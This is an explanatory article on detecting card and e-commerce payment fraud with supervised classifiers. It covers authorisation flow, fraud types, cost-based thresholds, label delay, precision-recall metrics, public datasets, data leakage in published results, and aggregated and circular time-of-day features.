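# Detecting card and e-commerce payment fraud with supervised models: behavioural features, drift and adversarial weaknesses

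## How a card payment is approved, scored and later found to be fraud

Payment card fraud is the use of a card or its details without the holder's permission. Banks, card networks and online merchants try to catch it as each payment arrives, largely with software that compares the payment with earlier ones and estimates how likely it is to be fraud. This software is usually a supervised classifier, a statistical model trained on past payments whose outcomes are known. Most of the useful information describes behaviour: how often a card is used, for what amounts, at which merchants and from which devices. Behaviour changes as customers' habits shift and fraudsters look for ways to avoid detection, so a classifier that worked well last year may do worse now.

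Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a press release from a card-industry trade newsletter, puts worldwide losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, on card volume of $51.920 trillion. That is 6.43 cents for every $100, down from 6.58 cents a year earlier. The total covers losses by card issuers, merchants and payment processors on credit, debit and prepaid cards. It excludes the cost of false declines, which are legitimate payments that a bank or merchant blocks as suspected fraud. The United States had 26.31% of the volume but 41.87% of the losses. It lost about 10 cents per $100, compared with about 5 cents in the rest of the world. Nilson Report attributes the gap to Americans' heavy online buying and to criminals who try out new online scams there.

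Nilson Report had not released a worldwide card fraud total for 2025 by early December 2026, though its *Editorial Calendar 2026* lists the subject for that month. In January, it expected the 2025 loss rate to have fallen again (*Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, 2026). Its publisher, David Robertson, attributes much of the improvement to AI. But PINs, chips, encryption and tokenisation (the replacement of card numbers with stand-in codes) spread over the same years, and a worldwide total cannot separate their effect from that of better models.

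### Types of card fraud

There is no agreed way to classify card fraud, according to *Credit card fraud scenarios*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook. Knowing four types is enough to follow most of the research.

The costliest type of card fraud in the UK is the use of stolen card details in card-not-present payments, which are made remotely, such as online, without the physical card being read. This fraud accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost on UK-issued cards in 2025, according to figures from the analytics company FICO reported in Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). A fraudster needs only the card's number, its expiry date and usually its security code. FICO's *What Are the Different Card Fraud Types* compares the trade in stolen card data to a supply chain. Some criminals harvest the data through breaches or skimming,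 others check and resell it, and "cashers" use it to buy goods for resale.

In lost or stolen card fraud, the criminal uses the physical card, typically in a shop or at a cash machine. This fraud cost £111.7 million in the UK in 2024, roughly a quarter of the losses from card-not-present fraud.

In an account takeover, the fraudster gets into a customer's account at a bank or an online shop and spends from it, often with a card saved there. The account, saved address and purchase history are genuine, so the payment can look more ordinary than one from a stranger typing in a card number for the first time.

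Card testing means making small payments to check whether stolen card details still work. Stolen numbers are traded in bulk and issuers have already cancelled some of them, so a fraudster tries many and keeps the ones that go through. Card testing was among the five attacks that had hit at least a third of merchants in Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 merchants by Visa and the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association. The larger purchase that follows matters more than the test itself, and a small, odd payment may be the only warning of it.

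In a scam, someone posing as a trusted brand or institution persuades the cardholder to make the payment. The cardholder passes any identity check and is probably using their usual device, so a classifier that looks for signs that someone else is paying has much less to find. Most work on card fraud detection concerns payments that the cardholder did not authorise. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in scam-related fraud attempts between July and December 2025 (*Biannual Threats Report*, 2026), and Chain Store Age's *Scams now dominate consumer payment fraud category* reported from the same research that scams had become the largest category of consumer payment fraud.

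### From checkout to approval

When a cardholder orders a €180 pair of headphones from an online shop, the merchant can check the order before any bank receives it. The merchant also has information that the banks lack, namely the customer's account, their browsing before the purchase and the delivery address. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe such a check in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com. A decision system combines a classifier's output with rules written by fraud investigators, then lets the order through, asks for additional verification or blocks it. It can also pass the case to an investigator, who may cancel the order afterwards. Merchants in the Visa survey reported screening 21% of their orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024.

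If the order goes ahead, the merchant sends an authorisation request to its acquirer, the bank or other institution that processes its card payments. The acquirer forwards the request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the request, and its response returns by the same route. This takes seconds, according to Visa (2026), and only a small part of that time is available for the fraud check.

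Mastercard sells issuers a risk score for each payment to help them decide whether to approve or decline it, and its *Risk decisioning* page gives the scoring time as 125 milliseconds. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes running thousands of business rules in tens of milliseconds, putting every transaction through several AI models in parallel, and deciding on a bank's behalf when the bank's own system is down. These are Mastercard's own figures, but they give the order of magnitude. A decision this fast leaves no time to phone the customer or run a slow search through years of card history, so institutions often compute summaries of each card's past in advance.

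Some payments that look risky also go through step-up authentication, an extra identity check such as a one-time code or a fingerprint in the banking app. Online card payments commonly use the 3-D Secure protocol, which links the merchant's checkout to the issuer so that the issuer can check the customer before the authorisation request goes out. Strong customer authentication is the form of this check set out in European law.

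Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give one of the fuller accounts of the issuer's side, based on the system that their industrial partner ran. It had five layers:

- The terminal checked the PIN where there was one, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit, within a few milliseconds.
- Blocking rules stopped payments that were plainly suspect. They were simple if-then statements that used only the facts of the request, with no look at the card's history.
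- Scoring rules, also written by experts, did use history. The paper's example gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one.
- A classifier gave each payment a probability of fraud.
- Investigators looked at the most suspicious payments and called the cardholders.

Only the first two layers acted before approval. The classifier scored payments that the issuer had already authorised, so it could not stop the headphones purchase. It could only help the bank block the card before the next one. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes the same order, and adds that newer systems can text the cardholder directly about the riskiest cases, without involving an investigator. Network scores like Mastercard's arrive early enough to affect approval. This timing matters when reading research, because a model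 that runs after approval can use slower and richer computations than one that has a tenth of a second to respond.

Rules remain in use alongside classifiers because an investigator who spots a new trick can write a rule against it the same day, whereas a classifier needs examples of it first. Mastercard says that its customers can make more than 450 rule changes a week. But according to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, rules catch only the schemes that investigators already know, and only those that show up in a few features at once.

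### How a score becomes a decision

A supervised classifier is trained on a table of past payments. Each row describes one payment, and a label column records whether it turned out to be fraudulent. The descriptive columns are called features. A raw feature is a fact about the single payment being scored. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) describes data whose raw features include the time, the amount, how the card's details were entered, and the merchant's type and country. The records also hold facts about the cardholder and the card, such as age, country of residence and credit limit. An aggregated feature is a number computed from earlier payments on the same card, device or merchant. A velocity feature is an aggregated feature that counts or sums activity within a recent time window, such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours.

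Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high scores to the fraudulent rows and low scores to the legitimate ones. The model can then score payments that are not in the table, from 0 to 1. People usually set two thresholds to decide what to do with each payment. If the score is below the lower threshold, the payment is approved. If it is between the two, the customer is challenged with step-up authentication, and if it is above the higher one, the payment is declined.

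The best thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Tax and colleagues suggest counting the missed income as the cost of blocking a good customer, and the financial loss as the cost of letting a fraud through. In an example with invented round figures, the €180 order has a probability *p* of being fraud, and declining a genuine customer costs the merchant €20. A challenge costs €2 on average for a genuine customer, because a few give up. One fraudster in ten gets past the challenge.

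| Decision | Cost if legitimate | Cost if fraud | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | €0 | €180 | 180*p* |
| Challenge | €2 | €18 | 2(1 − *p*) + 18*p* |
| Decline | €20 | €0 | 20(1 − *p*) |

The cheapest choice is to approve the payment when *p* is below about 1.2%, decline it when *p* is above 50%, and challenge the customer with an extra check in between. Without a challenge, the merchant should decline everything above 10%, so a challenge that works prevents many genuine customers from being declined. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, lists the theft of one-time passwords as a popular tactic in 2025. If half of fraudsters could pass the challenge instead of one in ten, it would be worth using only when *p* is between about 2% and 17%.

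This arithmetic holds only if a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of fraud. Tax and colleagues warn that matching scores to probabilities in this way, called calibration, is hard because the share of fraud among payments can change quickly. Some costs, such as damage to a merchant's reputation, are also hard to quantify. Many institutions set thresholds partly by how much work they can handle. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the daily alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number that investigators have time to check. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of fraud caught, but usually reduces precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

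### How a payment gets its label

The classifier learns from labelled payments, and the labels come from several sources, all imperfect. The quickest is an investigator calling the cardholder about an alert. If the cardholder confirms fraud, the bank blocks the card and investigators typically review its other recent payments, so one call can label several of them. But investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and these are payments that already looked suspicious, so the newest labels come from an unrepresentative sample.

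Most unflagged frauds come to light when the customer complains. The cardholder sees an unfamiliar purchase on a statement and tells the issuer they never made it, which leads to a chargeback, the reversal of the disputed payment. The merchant loses the money and often learns only then that the order was fraudulent. According to *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a guide from the payment company SeamlessChex, cardholders have 120 days to dispute a Visa payment as fraud, and the merchant then has 30 days to respond. The time between a payment and the discovery of its true status, called the label delay, can therefore last months.

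Banks treat the great majority of payments as legitimate without anyone ever confirming it. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment that drew no complaint entered the training data as genuine after a set period, for example a month. With a 120-day chargeback window, some of these payments may still turn into chargebacks after the month ends. Others are frauds that the cardholder never notices, which seems most likely with the small sums used in card testing.

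If the merchant refuses the headphones order, no money moves, no customer complains, and nobody finds out whether the refusal was right. Tax and colleagues point out that automatic blocking hides labels in this way, and that a control group can supply less biased data. The merchant deliberately lets this group's payments through, and some of them will be fraud.

Some customers dispute purchases they did make, which the industry calls first-party misuse. Some do it to get goods for free, while others may not recognise a merchant's name on the statement. Merchants in the Visa survey believed that 17% of their fraud disputes were of this kind, down from 20% a year earlier, yet 64% said the problem was growing. Both figures are merchants' own impressions, and merchants have a reason to suspect the customer because they lose the money. If 17% is about right, a merchant that trains a model directly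 on its chargebacks is giving it fraud examples of which about one in six is an ordinary purchase by a genuine customer. Merchants can contest such disputes with evidence about the item, the device or the account. But they put the average cost of resolving a dispute at more than $80, so a false claim over a $30 purchase is hardly worth contesting, and the purchase stays labelled as fraud.

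## How fraud detection is measured, and on what data

Researchers judge a classifier by comparing its decisions with these labels, so errors in the labels distort its scores. For example, if a system flags a fraud that the cardholder never noticed, the correct flag is counted as a mistake. The rarity of fraud is a bigger problem because it makes accuracy, the most familiar measure, useless.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

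Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system raises 500 alerts, and 100 of them turn out to be fraud.

| | Fraud | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| No alert | 100 | 99,400 | 99,500 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Suppose a system flags 500 of 100,000 payments, and 100 of those flagged are among the 200 that are fraudulent. Its recall is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and its precision is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that it flags, is 400 out of 99,800, or 0.4%. Its accuracy, the share of all payments that it classifies correctly, is 99.5%. A system that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 99.8%, because it would be right about every legitimate payment.

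Class imbalance, the rarity of fraud among payments, affects training as well as measurement. A classifier trained only to minimise its errors can do well by labelling almost every payment legitimate, so developers often give frauds more weight in training or add artificial ones.

With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the bank's system produces four false alerts for every true one, a ratio that depends heavily on how common fraud is. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy and precision change with the share of fraud even if the classifier stays the same, while recall and the false-positive rate may stay constant. If the system kept its 50% recall and 0.4% false-positive rate, its precision would be 20% with 0.2% fraud, 82% with 3.5% fraud, and 99% on a test set that was half fraud. Precision figures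 from datasets with different fraud rates are therefore not comparable.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.29 for the bank's system. It describes a single threshold. To see all thresholds at once, researchers plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. They usually compute it as average precision:

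AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the *n*-th threshold, counting down from the highest score. If a test set has three frauds and the classifier ranks them first, third and sixth, precision at those points is 1, 2/3 and 1/2. Each fraud adds a third to recall, so the average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.72. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the fraud rate, which is 0.002 for the bank.

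Many papers instead report ROC-AUC, the area under a curve of recall against the false-positive rate. ROC-AUC does not change with the fraud rate and can hide large differences in practical value. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared several classifiers on the best-known public card dataset. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, and logistic regression, which scores a weighted sum of the features, both had a ROC-AUC of 0.973, but the forest had a PR-AUC of 0.847 and logistic regression 0.754. When at least 90% of alerts had to be correct, the forest caught 82% of the frauds and logistic regression caught 34%.

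### Measures closer to real use

Investigators have limited time, so the top of the ranking matters most to them. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe precision at K, the share of frauds among the K payments with the highest scores. They also mention measuring the area under the precision-recall curve only where recall is below 0.2, because experts would not have time to check the alerts beyond that point. Tax and colleagues say that alerts need high precision to avoid alarm fatigue. They also suggest grouping alerts from one attack, such as those from the same IP address, into a single investigation.

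Counting payments can also misrepresent investigators' work, because an investigator who confirms one fraud blocks the whole card. Suppose the bank's 200 frauds were on 80 cards, and its 500 alerts covered 400 cards, 60 of them compromised. It would have found 75% of the compromised cards while catching 50% of the fraudulent payments, and 15% of its calls would have reached a real victim. Timing also matters, because catching only the last payment of a spree identifies the card but doesn't prevent the earlier losses.

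All of these measures treat a €5 fraud and a €5,000 fraud alike, so the money involved has to be measured separately. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) uses dollar recall, the share of fraudulent money caught, and dollar precision, the share of flagged money that was fraudulent. The test flagged the riskiest 1% of 118,108 online payments, or about 1,180. There were 4,064 frauds in total, so even a perfect system could have caught only 29% of them by number.

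When Wu ranked payments by the classifier's score, the alerts caught 19% of the fraudulent money (dollar recall), and 89% of the flagged money was fraudulent (dollar precision). Ranking by score times amount raised dollar recall to 38% but cut dollar precision to 33%. PR-AUC fell from 0.548 to 0.307, so a team choosing by PR-AUC would have rejected the ranking that caught twice as much fraudulent money.

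Neither of Wu's measures subtracts the cost of false declines. Suppose the bank declined all 500 flagged payments, each worth €180, and lost €20 for every genuine customer it turned away. It would prevent €18,000 of fraud and lose €8,000, a net saving of €10,000 out of the €36,000 at risk. If a false decline cost €50, because some customers switched to another card, the bank would be €2,000 worse off than with no system. Precision and recall would be the same in both cases. The public datasets do not record what customers do after a decline, so anyone calculating net savings from them has to assume that cost.

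### The public datasets

Card data are private, and in their 2020 survey Lucas and Jurgovsky found only one public set of real card transactions. Most published work relies on a few datasets.

| Dataset | Origin | Payments | Fraud | Period | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card set | Real | 284,807 | 0.17% | Two days in 2013 | Scrambled, except time and amount |
| IEEE-CIS | Real, online only | 590,540 | 3.5% | About six months | Mostly anonymised |
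| Sparkov | Simulated | 1,852,394 | 0.52% | 2019–2020 | Readable |
| Université Libre de Bruxelles generator | Simulated | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user | Readable |

The European card set has 492 frauds. To protect customers, its publishers used principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them. The first sum captures as much of the variation in the data as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. They released 28 of these sums, together with the amount and the time since the first payment, but kept the names and values of the other original columns private.

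A classifier can still find patterns in scrambled columns, but without card or merchant identifiers, researchers cannot count a card's payments in the last 24 hours or test whether that count helps detect fraud. An investigator cannot interpret an explanation that a payment looked risky because "V14" was low. The data also cover only two days, which is too short to show how fraud changes over months.

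Scrambling especially limits research on attacks. A fraudster can choose an amount or a merchant, but not the value of a scrambled feature such as V14. Changing V14 alone might mean changing many original facts at once, including some the fraudster does not control. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark for attacks on financial classifiers, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) could not write meaningful rules for which altered payments in this dataset would be possible.

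The order of the columns has no meaning either. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, criticise papers that applied convolutional networks to the dataset. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring inputs, such as adjacent pixels in an image, but neighbouring columns in this dataset are not related in that way.

The small number of frauds also makes close comparisons unreliable. Five-fold cross-validation tests on each fifth of the data in turn after training on the rest. Each test portion has about 98 frauds, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by about one percentage point. The F1 score of Musayev's random forest had a standard deviation of 0.021 across the five portions, so a 0.01 gain in F1 is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

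Conclusions from this set may not carry over to other data. Musayev found that a better threshold did not help the forest on this set but raised its F1 by 0.10 on average across 45 other classification tasks. None of those tasks involved payments and 30 were synthetic, so they don't represent card fraud either, but the difference is still a good reason not to generalise from one dataset.

IEEE-CIS is more useful for studying online fraud because it contains card-not-present payments, supplied by the payment company Vesta. Vesta anonymised most of the fields, but some, such as the amount, are readable. There is no account identifier, so researchers combine six card fields into a substitute. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, found 12,687 such combinations among 354,324 payments, an average of 28 payments each over about 100 days. Some combinations may well cover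 several customers, which would make any measure of individual behaviour less accurate.

Sparkov is a simulated dataset that includes merchant categories, locations, times, customer details and a history for each cardholder, all of which the real datasets lack. Models do far better on Sparkov than on real data. Wu's standard XGBoost classifier, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, reached a PR-AUC of 0.930 on Sparkov and 0.548 on IEEE-CIS. Removing every feature based on the transaction amount cut the Sparkov score to 0.336, which suggests that the simulator distinguishes fraud largely by unusual amounts. Removing the amount field from IEEE-CIS made little difference, though its anonymised columns may still contain the same information.

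The Université Libre de Bruxelles generator, which comes with the Fraud Detection Handbook, uses explicit rules to label payments as fraud. It marks every payment above 220 as fraud, along with all payments at certain compromised terminals for 28 days. For some customers, it also multiplies a third of their payment amounts by five for two weeks and marks those payments as fraud. The resulting data is useful for checking that a method can find a pattern known to be there, but it provides little evidence of how often real fraudsters behave that way.

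### How published scores become inflated

Musayev reports that published F1 scores on the European set range from about 0.70 to above 0.98. Much of the spread probably comes from data leakage, where a model is trained on information it would not have when scoring a real payment. Three forms of leakage are common in fraud research.

#### Random instead of chronological splits

A deployed classifier is trained on past payments and scores later ones. A random train-test split mixes the two, so the classifier can learn about a fraud scheme from its later payments and then be credited with detecting the earlier ones.

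Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random cross-validation with tests that always trained on earlier rows. Training on the past leaves less data in the early rounds, which lowers scores for a reason unrelated to time, so Roth added a random test with training sets of the same size. On a card fraud dataset of about 284,000 rows, the random split raised ROC-AUC by 0.013. On a sample of 20,000 rows, the increase was 0.12, but this figure is uncertain because a random sample of that size would have only about 35 frauds.

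Even the smaller figure may understate the problem for banks. If this is the European set, as its size suggests, it covers only two days, which gives fraud little time to change. Roth also uses ROC-AUC, which can stay almost the same when precision changes a lot.

#### The same card in training and test data

A thief may use a card three times in an hour. If a random split puts two of those payments in the training set and one in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the card. Researchers cannot check for this in the European dataset because it has no card identifier.

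Uddin ran a more careful test on IEEE-CIS, training on the first 60% of payments, tuning on the next 20% and testing once on the last 20%. To check that features used only past data, Uddin cut the data off at the end of the training period and recomputed the features. Any feature that changed must have used later payments. The card counts in an earlier version of the study failed this check on every row because they covered the whole dataset.

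Under the new design, which splits the data chronologically, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.5025 and Uddin's method, which combines XGBoost with a neural network, had 0.5045, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Uddin withdrew the higher results reported for the method in the earlier version, which used a random split. Wu's 0.548 on the same chronological split supports a figure of roughly 0.50 to 0.55 for this kind of model.

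The training and test periods still share most of their cards. In Uddin's test, 97.9% of payments had a card combination that also appeared in training. This overlap is acceptable in itself because it resembles a bank scoring its existing customers, but the test does not show how the system would handle new ones. FraudBench splits its data at random, so its scores before any attack are not comparable with these results.

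#### Oversampling before the split

Many researchers balance the data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial frauds. It picks a real fraud, finds a similar one, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + δ(x_k − x_i)

Here x_i and x_k are the two real frauds, and δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the artificial frauds are created before the data is split, a fraud in the test set may have helped to create several of those in the training set. The test set will also contain many artificial frauds, which changes what precision means.

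Hayat and Magnier made this mistake on purpose by applying SMOTE to the whole European set before splitting it. They then trained a network with a single neuron, which achieved 97.6% precision and 93.9% recall. With a hidden layer of 16 neurons, recall reached 99.9%. They did not run the same networks with a correct split, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of leakage.

The results look too good partly because the test set is balanced. On that set, where half the payments are fraud, the single neuron's scores imply a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. At the dataset's real fraud rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 7%, and the 16-neuron version about 18%. Hayat and Magnier found or suspected balancing before the train-test split in about half of the 20 published methods they tabulated.

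In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) applied SMOTE in the correct order and reported 93.0% precision and 92.5% recall. The near-perfect scores for the incorrect order came from another team's 2021 paper, so Kabane's study is not a direct comparison of the two orders, although it is often cited as one.

Kabane's own numbers also look too high. Kabane reports 96.5% precision, 91.5% recall and 99.96% accuracy without any balancing, but that precision and recall would produce an accuracy of about 99.98%. The figures fit better if the precision and recall are averages over the fraud and legitimate classes, in which case the model caught about 83% of the frauds, with a precision of about 93%.

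*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) studies fraud and compliance risks in company finance systems and also uses the European set, but follows a safer order. Mishra first set aside the latest part of each dataset for testing, then used an inner round of cross-validation on the rest to tune the models and an outer round to test them, applying SMOTE only to training data. Mishra reports that these precautions noticeably lowered previously inflated accuracy estimates.

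The order of the steps matters more for some techniques than for others. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of telecom customers who cancel their contracts, found that the wrong order inflated scores with SMOTE but not with class weights, which make errors on the rare class count more. Hayat and Magnier also object to rescaling features before the split, but Roth found that this changed ROC-AUC by no more than 0.005.

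Musayev's random forest is a useful reference for the European set, with an F1 score of 0.861 and a PR-AUC of 0.847. The study kept SMOTE and rescaling within the training data and chose thresholds on separate validation data, but its splits ignored time, so these scores may be slightly too high. A paper that reports 0.98 on the same data needs to explain how it avoided leakage, and many do not give enough detail to tell. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies of SMOTE methods from across machine learning. Of these, 34 state that resampling stayed within the training data, 36 do not say, and one reports numbers that imply it did not.

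## Features built from purchase frequency, amount and timing

A single payment gives a classifier little information. The raw features of the earlier €180 headphones order are the same whether the customer buys electronics every month or has only ever used the card for groceries and train tickets, yet the order is much more suspicious in the second case. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe fraud as a property of both the payment and its context. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) points out that a decision-tree model trained on raw features alone can analyse only the current payment.

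Most classifiers need the same number of columns for every payment, but one card may have three earlier payments and another 300. A card's whole history therefore cannot be used directly as input to these classifiers. Whitrow, Hand and colleagues (2009), in *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, also objected that a full series has too many dimensions and that its payments are too unlike one another. They replaced the series with a few totals.

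### The formula for an aggregated feature

To compute an aggregated feature for payment *i*, the bank chooses a window of *w* hours and collects the payments that the same card made in that time:

S = { *j* : cardⱼ = cardᵢ and 0 < tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ *w* }

Here t is the time of a payment. The bank can then keep only the payments that match a filter, such as the same country or the same type of merchant. Finally it summarises what is left, where x is the amount of a payment:

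- count = the number of payments in S
- sum = Σ xⱼ over S
- mean = sum / count

This notation is close to that in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016). *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (Tran, 2022) gives a more general version in which any column can replace the card, so the same formula also covers the history of a merchant or a device.

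The condition 0 < tᵢ − tⱼ excludes the payment itself and all later payments. Uddin's initial card counts broke this rule because they covered the whole dataset. The system in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) follows it and computes every history feature from earlier payments only.

Lucas and Jurgovsky warn that two kinds of filter are easy to confuse. In the original method, a feature might count the card's payments at one particular shoe shop in the last 24 hours. This count means the same thing for every payment, but it is nearly always zero. Later researchers instead counted the card's payments at the same merchant as the current payment. This count is more often informative, but the merchant it refers to can differ from one payment to the next.

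### How much history helps

According to Correa Bahnsen and colleagues, Whitrow and colleagues grouped the payments from the last 24, 60 or 168 hours by card or account, and then by payment type, merchant group, country or another field. They recorded the number of payments and the total spent in each group. They kept the windows short because older habits are a weaker guide to current ones, and because a 101st payment adds little information to the first 100.

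In two case studies on real data, using several classifiers and a cost-based performance measure, aggregation helped in many circumstances but not all, and the length of the window made a large difference. Aggregation worked particularly well with a random forest. It also has the advantage of not needing precise labels, probably because a three-day total can be marked as fraudulent without anyone knowing which of its payments was the fraud.

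Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs*, report that Whitrow's team found a 28% increase in detected fraud when a random forest used the aggregated features. They do not say how many false alerts came with the increase, or whether the 28% is relative or in percentage points. If a classifier had been catching 50 frauds out of 100, a relative gain would take it to 64 and a gain of 28 percentage points would take it to 78.

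Lucas and colleagues used all payments on Belgian credit cards from March to May 2015, training on the earlier weeks and testing on 8 to 31 May. They left a seven-day gap before the test period because investigators need about a week to establish which payments were fraudulent. They added four features for each card to the raw ones: the number of payments and the amount spent in the last 24 hours, and the same two figures restricted to one country.

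| PR-AUC of a random forest | Online | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.212 | 0.082 |
| Raw features and four card totals | 0.343 | 0.144 |

That is a gain of 62% online and 76% face-to-face, from four sums that a bank can compute easily. The face-to-face scores are lower partly because fraud was about 17 times rarer there. Other models also improved. The online score rose from 0.103 to 0.238 with AdaBoost, which combines many small trees, and from 0.015 to 0.092 with logistic regression. But logistic regression with the card totals still did worse than the random forest without them, though the team's method of coding categories as numbers put logistic regression at a disadvantage.

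### Gaps, deviations and combined filters

Counts and sums of payments became the usual starting point. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) tabulated the features that 11 studies built from payment history. Eight used a count of payments, seven a sum of amounts, and five the time between payments. Researchers often call this combination recency, frequency and monetary value.

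Recency is the time since the card's last payment, tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁. Lucas and Jurgovsky call it a promising sign because frauds often come in bursts. A gap of four minutes on a card normally used every few days is therefore informative even when the amount is small. *A point process model for rare event detection* (2022) found that fraud was much more likely when there had been a payment in the previous 14 days. This is consistent with bursts, but a two-week window is too long to demonstrate them.

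Another feature compares the payment amount with the card's own average. The simplest version is the ratio xᵢ / m, where xᵢ is the current amount and m is the card's mean payment over, say, 30 days. Another version is the number of standard deviations from the mean, (xᵢ − m) / s, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the card's amounts usually vary. With a mean of €38 and a standard deviation of €20, a €60 payment is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean and a €420 payment is about 19 above it. The feature list in *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) includes the current amount, the previous amount and the card's average over the last month, which can be used for such comparisons. Because a few payments are very large, some systems also compress the amount, usually by taking its logarithm, so that the step from €10 to €100 counts as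 much as the step from €100 to €1,000.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues added combined filters, which require two fields to match. In one example, a customer in Luxembourg pays €250 and €400 in shops early in the evening, then withdraws €250 from a cash machine there at 22:30. Without a filter, the count of payments in the 24 hours before the withdrawal is 2 and their sum is €650. If the filter requires the same type and country as the withdrawal, the count and sum are both zero, because the earlier payments were shop purchases.

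The number of features grows quickly. In an earlier study, the same team built 280 aggregated features by combining eight time windows, from one hour to a week, with filters on country, payment type, entry mode, merchant code and merchant group.

They measured the value of each set of features by savings, the share of fraudulent money that a classifier saves after paying for its alerts:

savings = Σ (yᵢ cᵢ xᵢ − cᵢ A) / Σ yᵢ xᵢ

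Here yᵢ is 1 if the payment is fraud, cᵢ is 1 if the classifier flags it, and A is the cost of handling one alert. The formula includes the cost of phoning a customer but not the income lost when the customer switches to another card after a false decline.

Compared with raw features alone, savings rose by an average of 201% with simple aggregates, 252% when combined filters were added, and 287% when the time-of-day features described below were added too. The combined filters improved on the simple aggregates only when used alongside them, and were worse as a replacement. The exact sizes are doubtful, because the paper also describes the first gain as a doubling, whereas a 201% increase would be a tripling. Even so, the simple aggregates brought most of the benefit, and each refinement added less.

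These results come from a difficult but unrepresentative sample. The card processor supplied 120 million payments, and the team selected 236,735 of them from the group where most fraud occurred, with a fraud rate of 1.5%. The test portion had about 1,000 frauds worth €262,167, so catching or missing a single fraud of €2,600 would change savings by one percentage point. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues do not say whether the test payments came later than the training ones. If they did not, leakage could have inflated the scores.

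### Why the hour of day needs a circle

Many people shop at regular hours, so a purchase at an unusual hour can be a warning. Fraud also varies through the day across cards in general, and rates were higher late at night in the data behind *Securing Agentic Commerce*. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* uses yes-or-no features for periods such as night or weekend. But a night flag treats all customers alike, including a nurse on night shifts who may do most of her shopping at 3 a.m.

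Features based on a customer's usual payment hour cannot rely on an arithmetic mean, because it treats 23:00 and 1:00 as 22 hours apart instead of two. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues give the example of payments at 2:00, 3:00, 22:00 and 23:00, whose mean is 12:30, although this customer never pays around midday.

The solution is to place each time on a circle, as on a 24-hour clock face. An hour *h* becomes the angle θ = 2π*h*/24, and each payment becomes the point (cos θ, sin θ). In the example, the four cosines average C = 0.851 and the four sines average S = 0.112. The direction of the point (C, S) gives the mean time, 00:30.

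The distance of that point from the centre shows how closely the times cluster. If all payments are at the same hour, the point lies on the circle. If they are spread evenly around the clock, it lies at the centre and there is no usual hour. The periodic standard deviation is

σ = √ ln( 1 / (S² + C²) )

which is 0.55 radians here, or about 2.1 hours.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues then fit a von Mises distribution, the equivalent of the bell curve for a circle. The probability density at angle θ is

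f(θ) = exp( κ cos(θ − μ) ) / ( 2π I₀(κ) )

where μ is the mean angle, κ sets how sharply the curve peaks, and I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. They set κ to 1/σ. The feature is 1 if the new payment falls inside the interval that should hold, for instance, 90% of the customer's payments, and 0 if it falls outside. For the four payments above, this interval runs from about 18:40 to 06:20, so a payment at midday gets a 0. It is wide because the times are spread out. The authors recommend using at least seven days of history, since a window shorter than a day contains only some of the hours at which the customer might normally pay.

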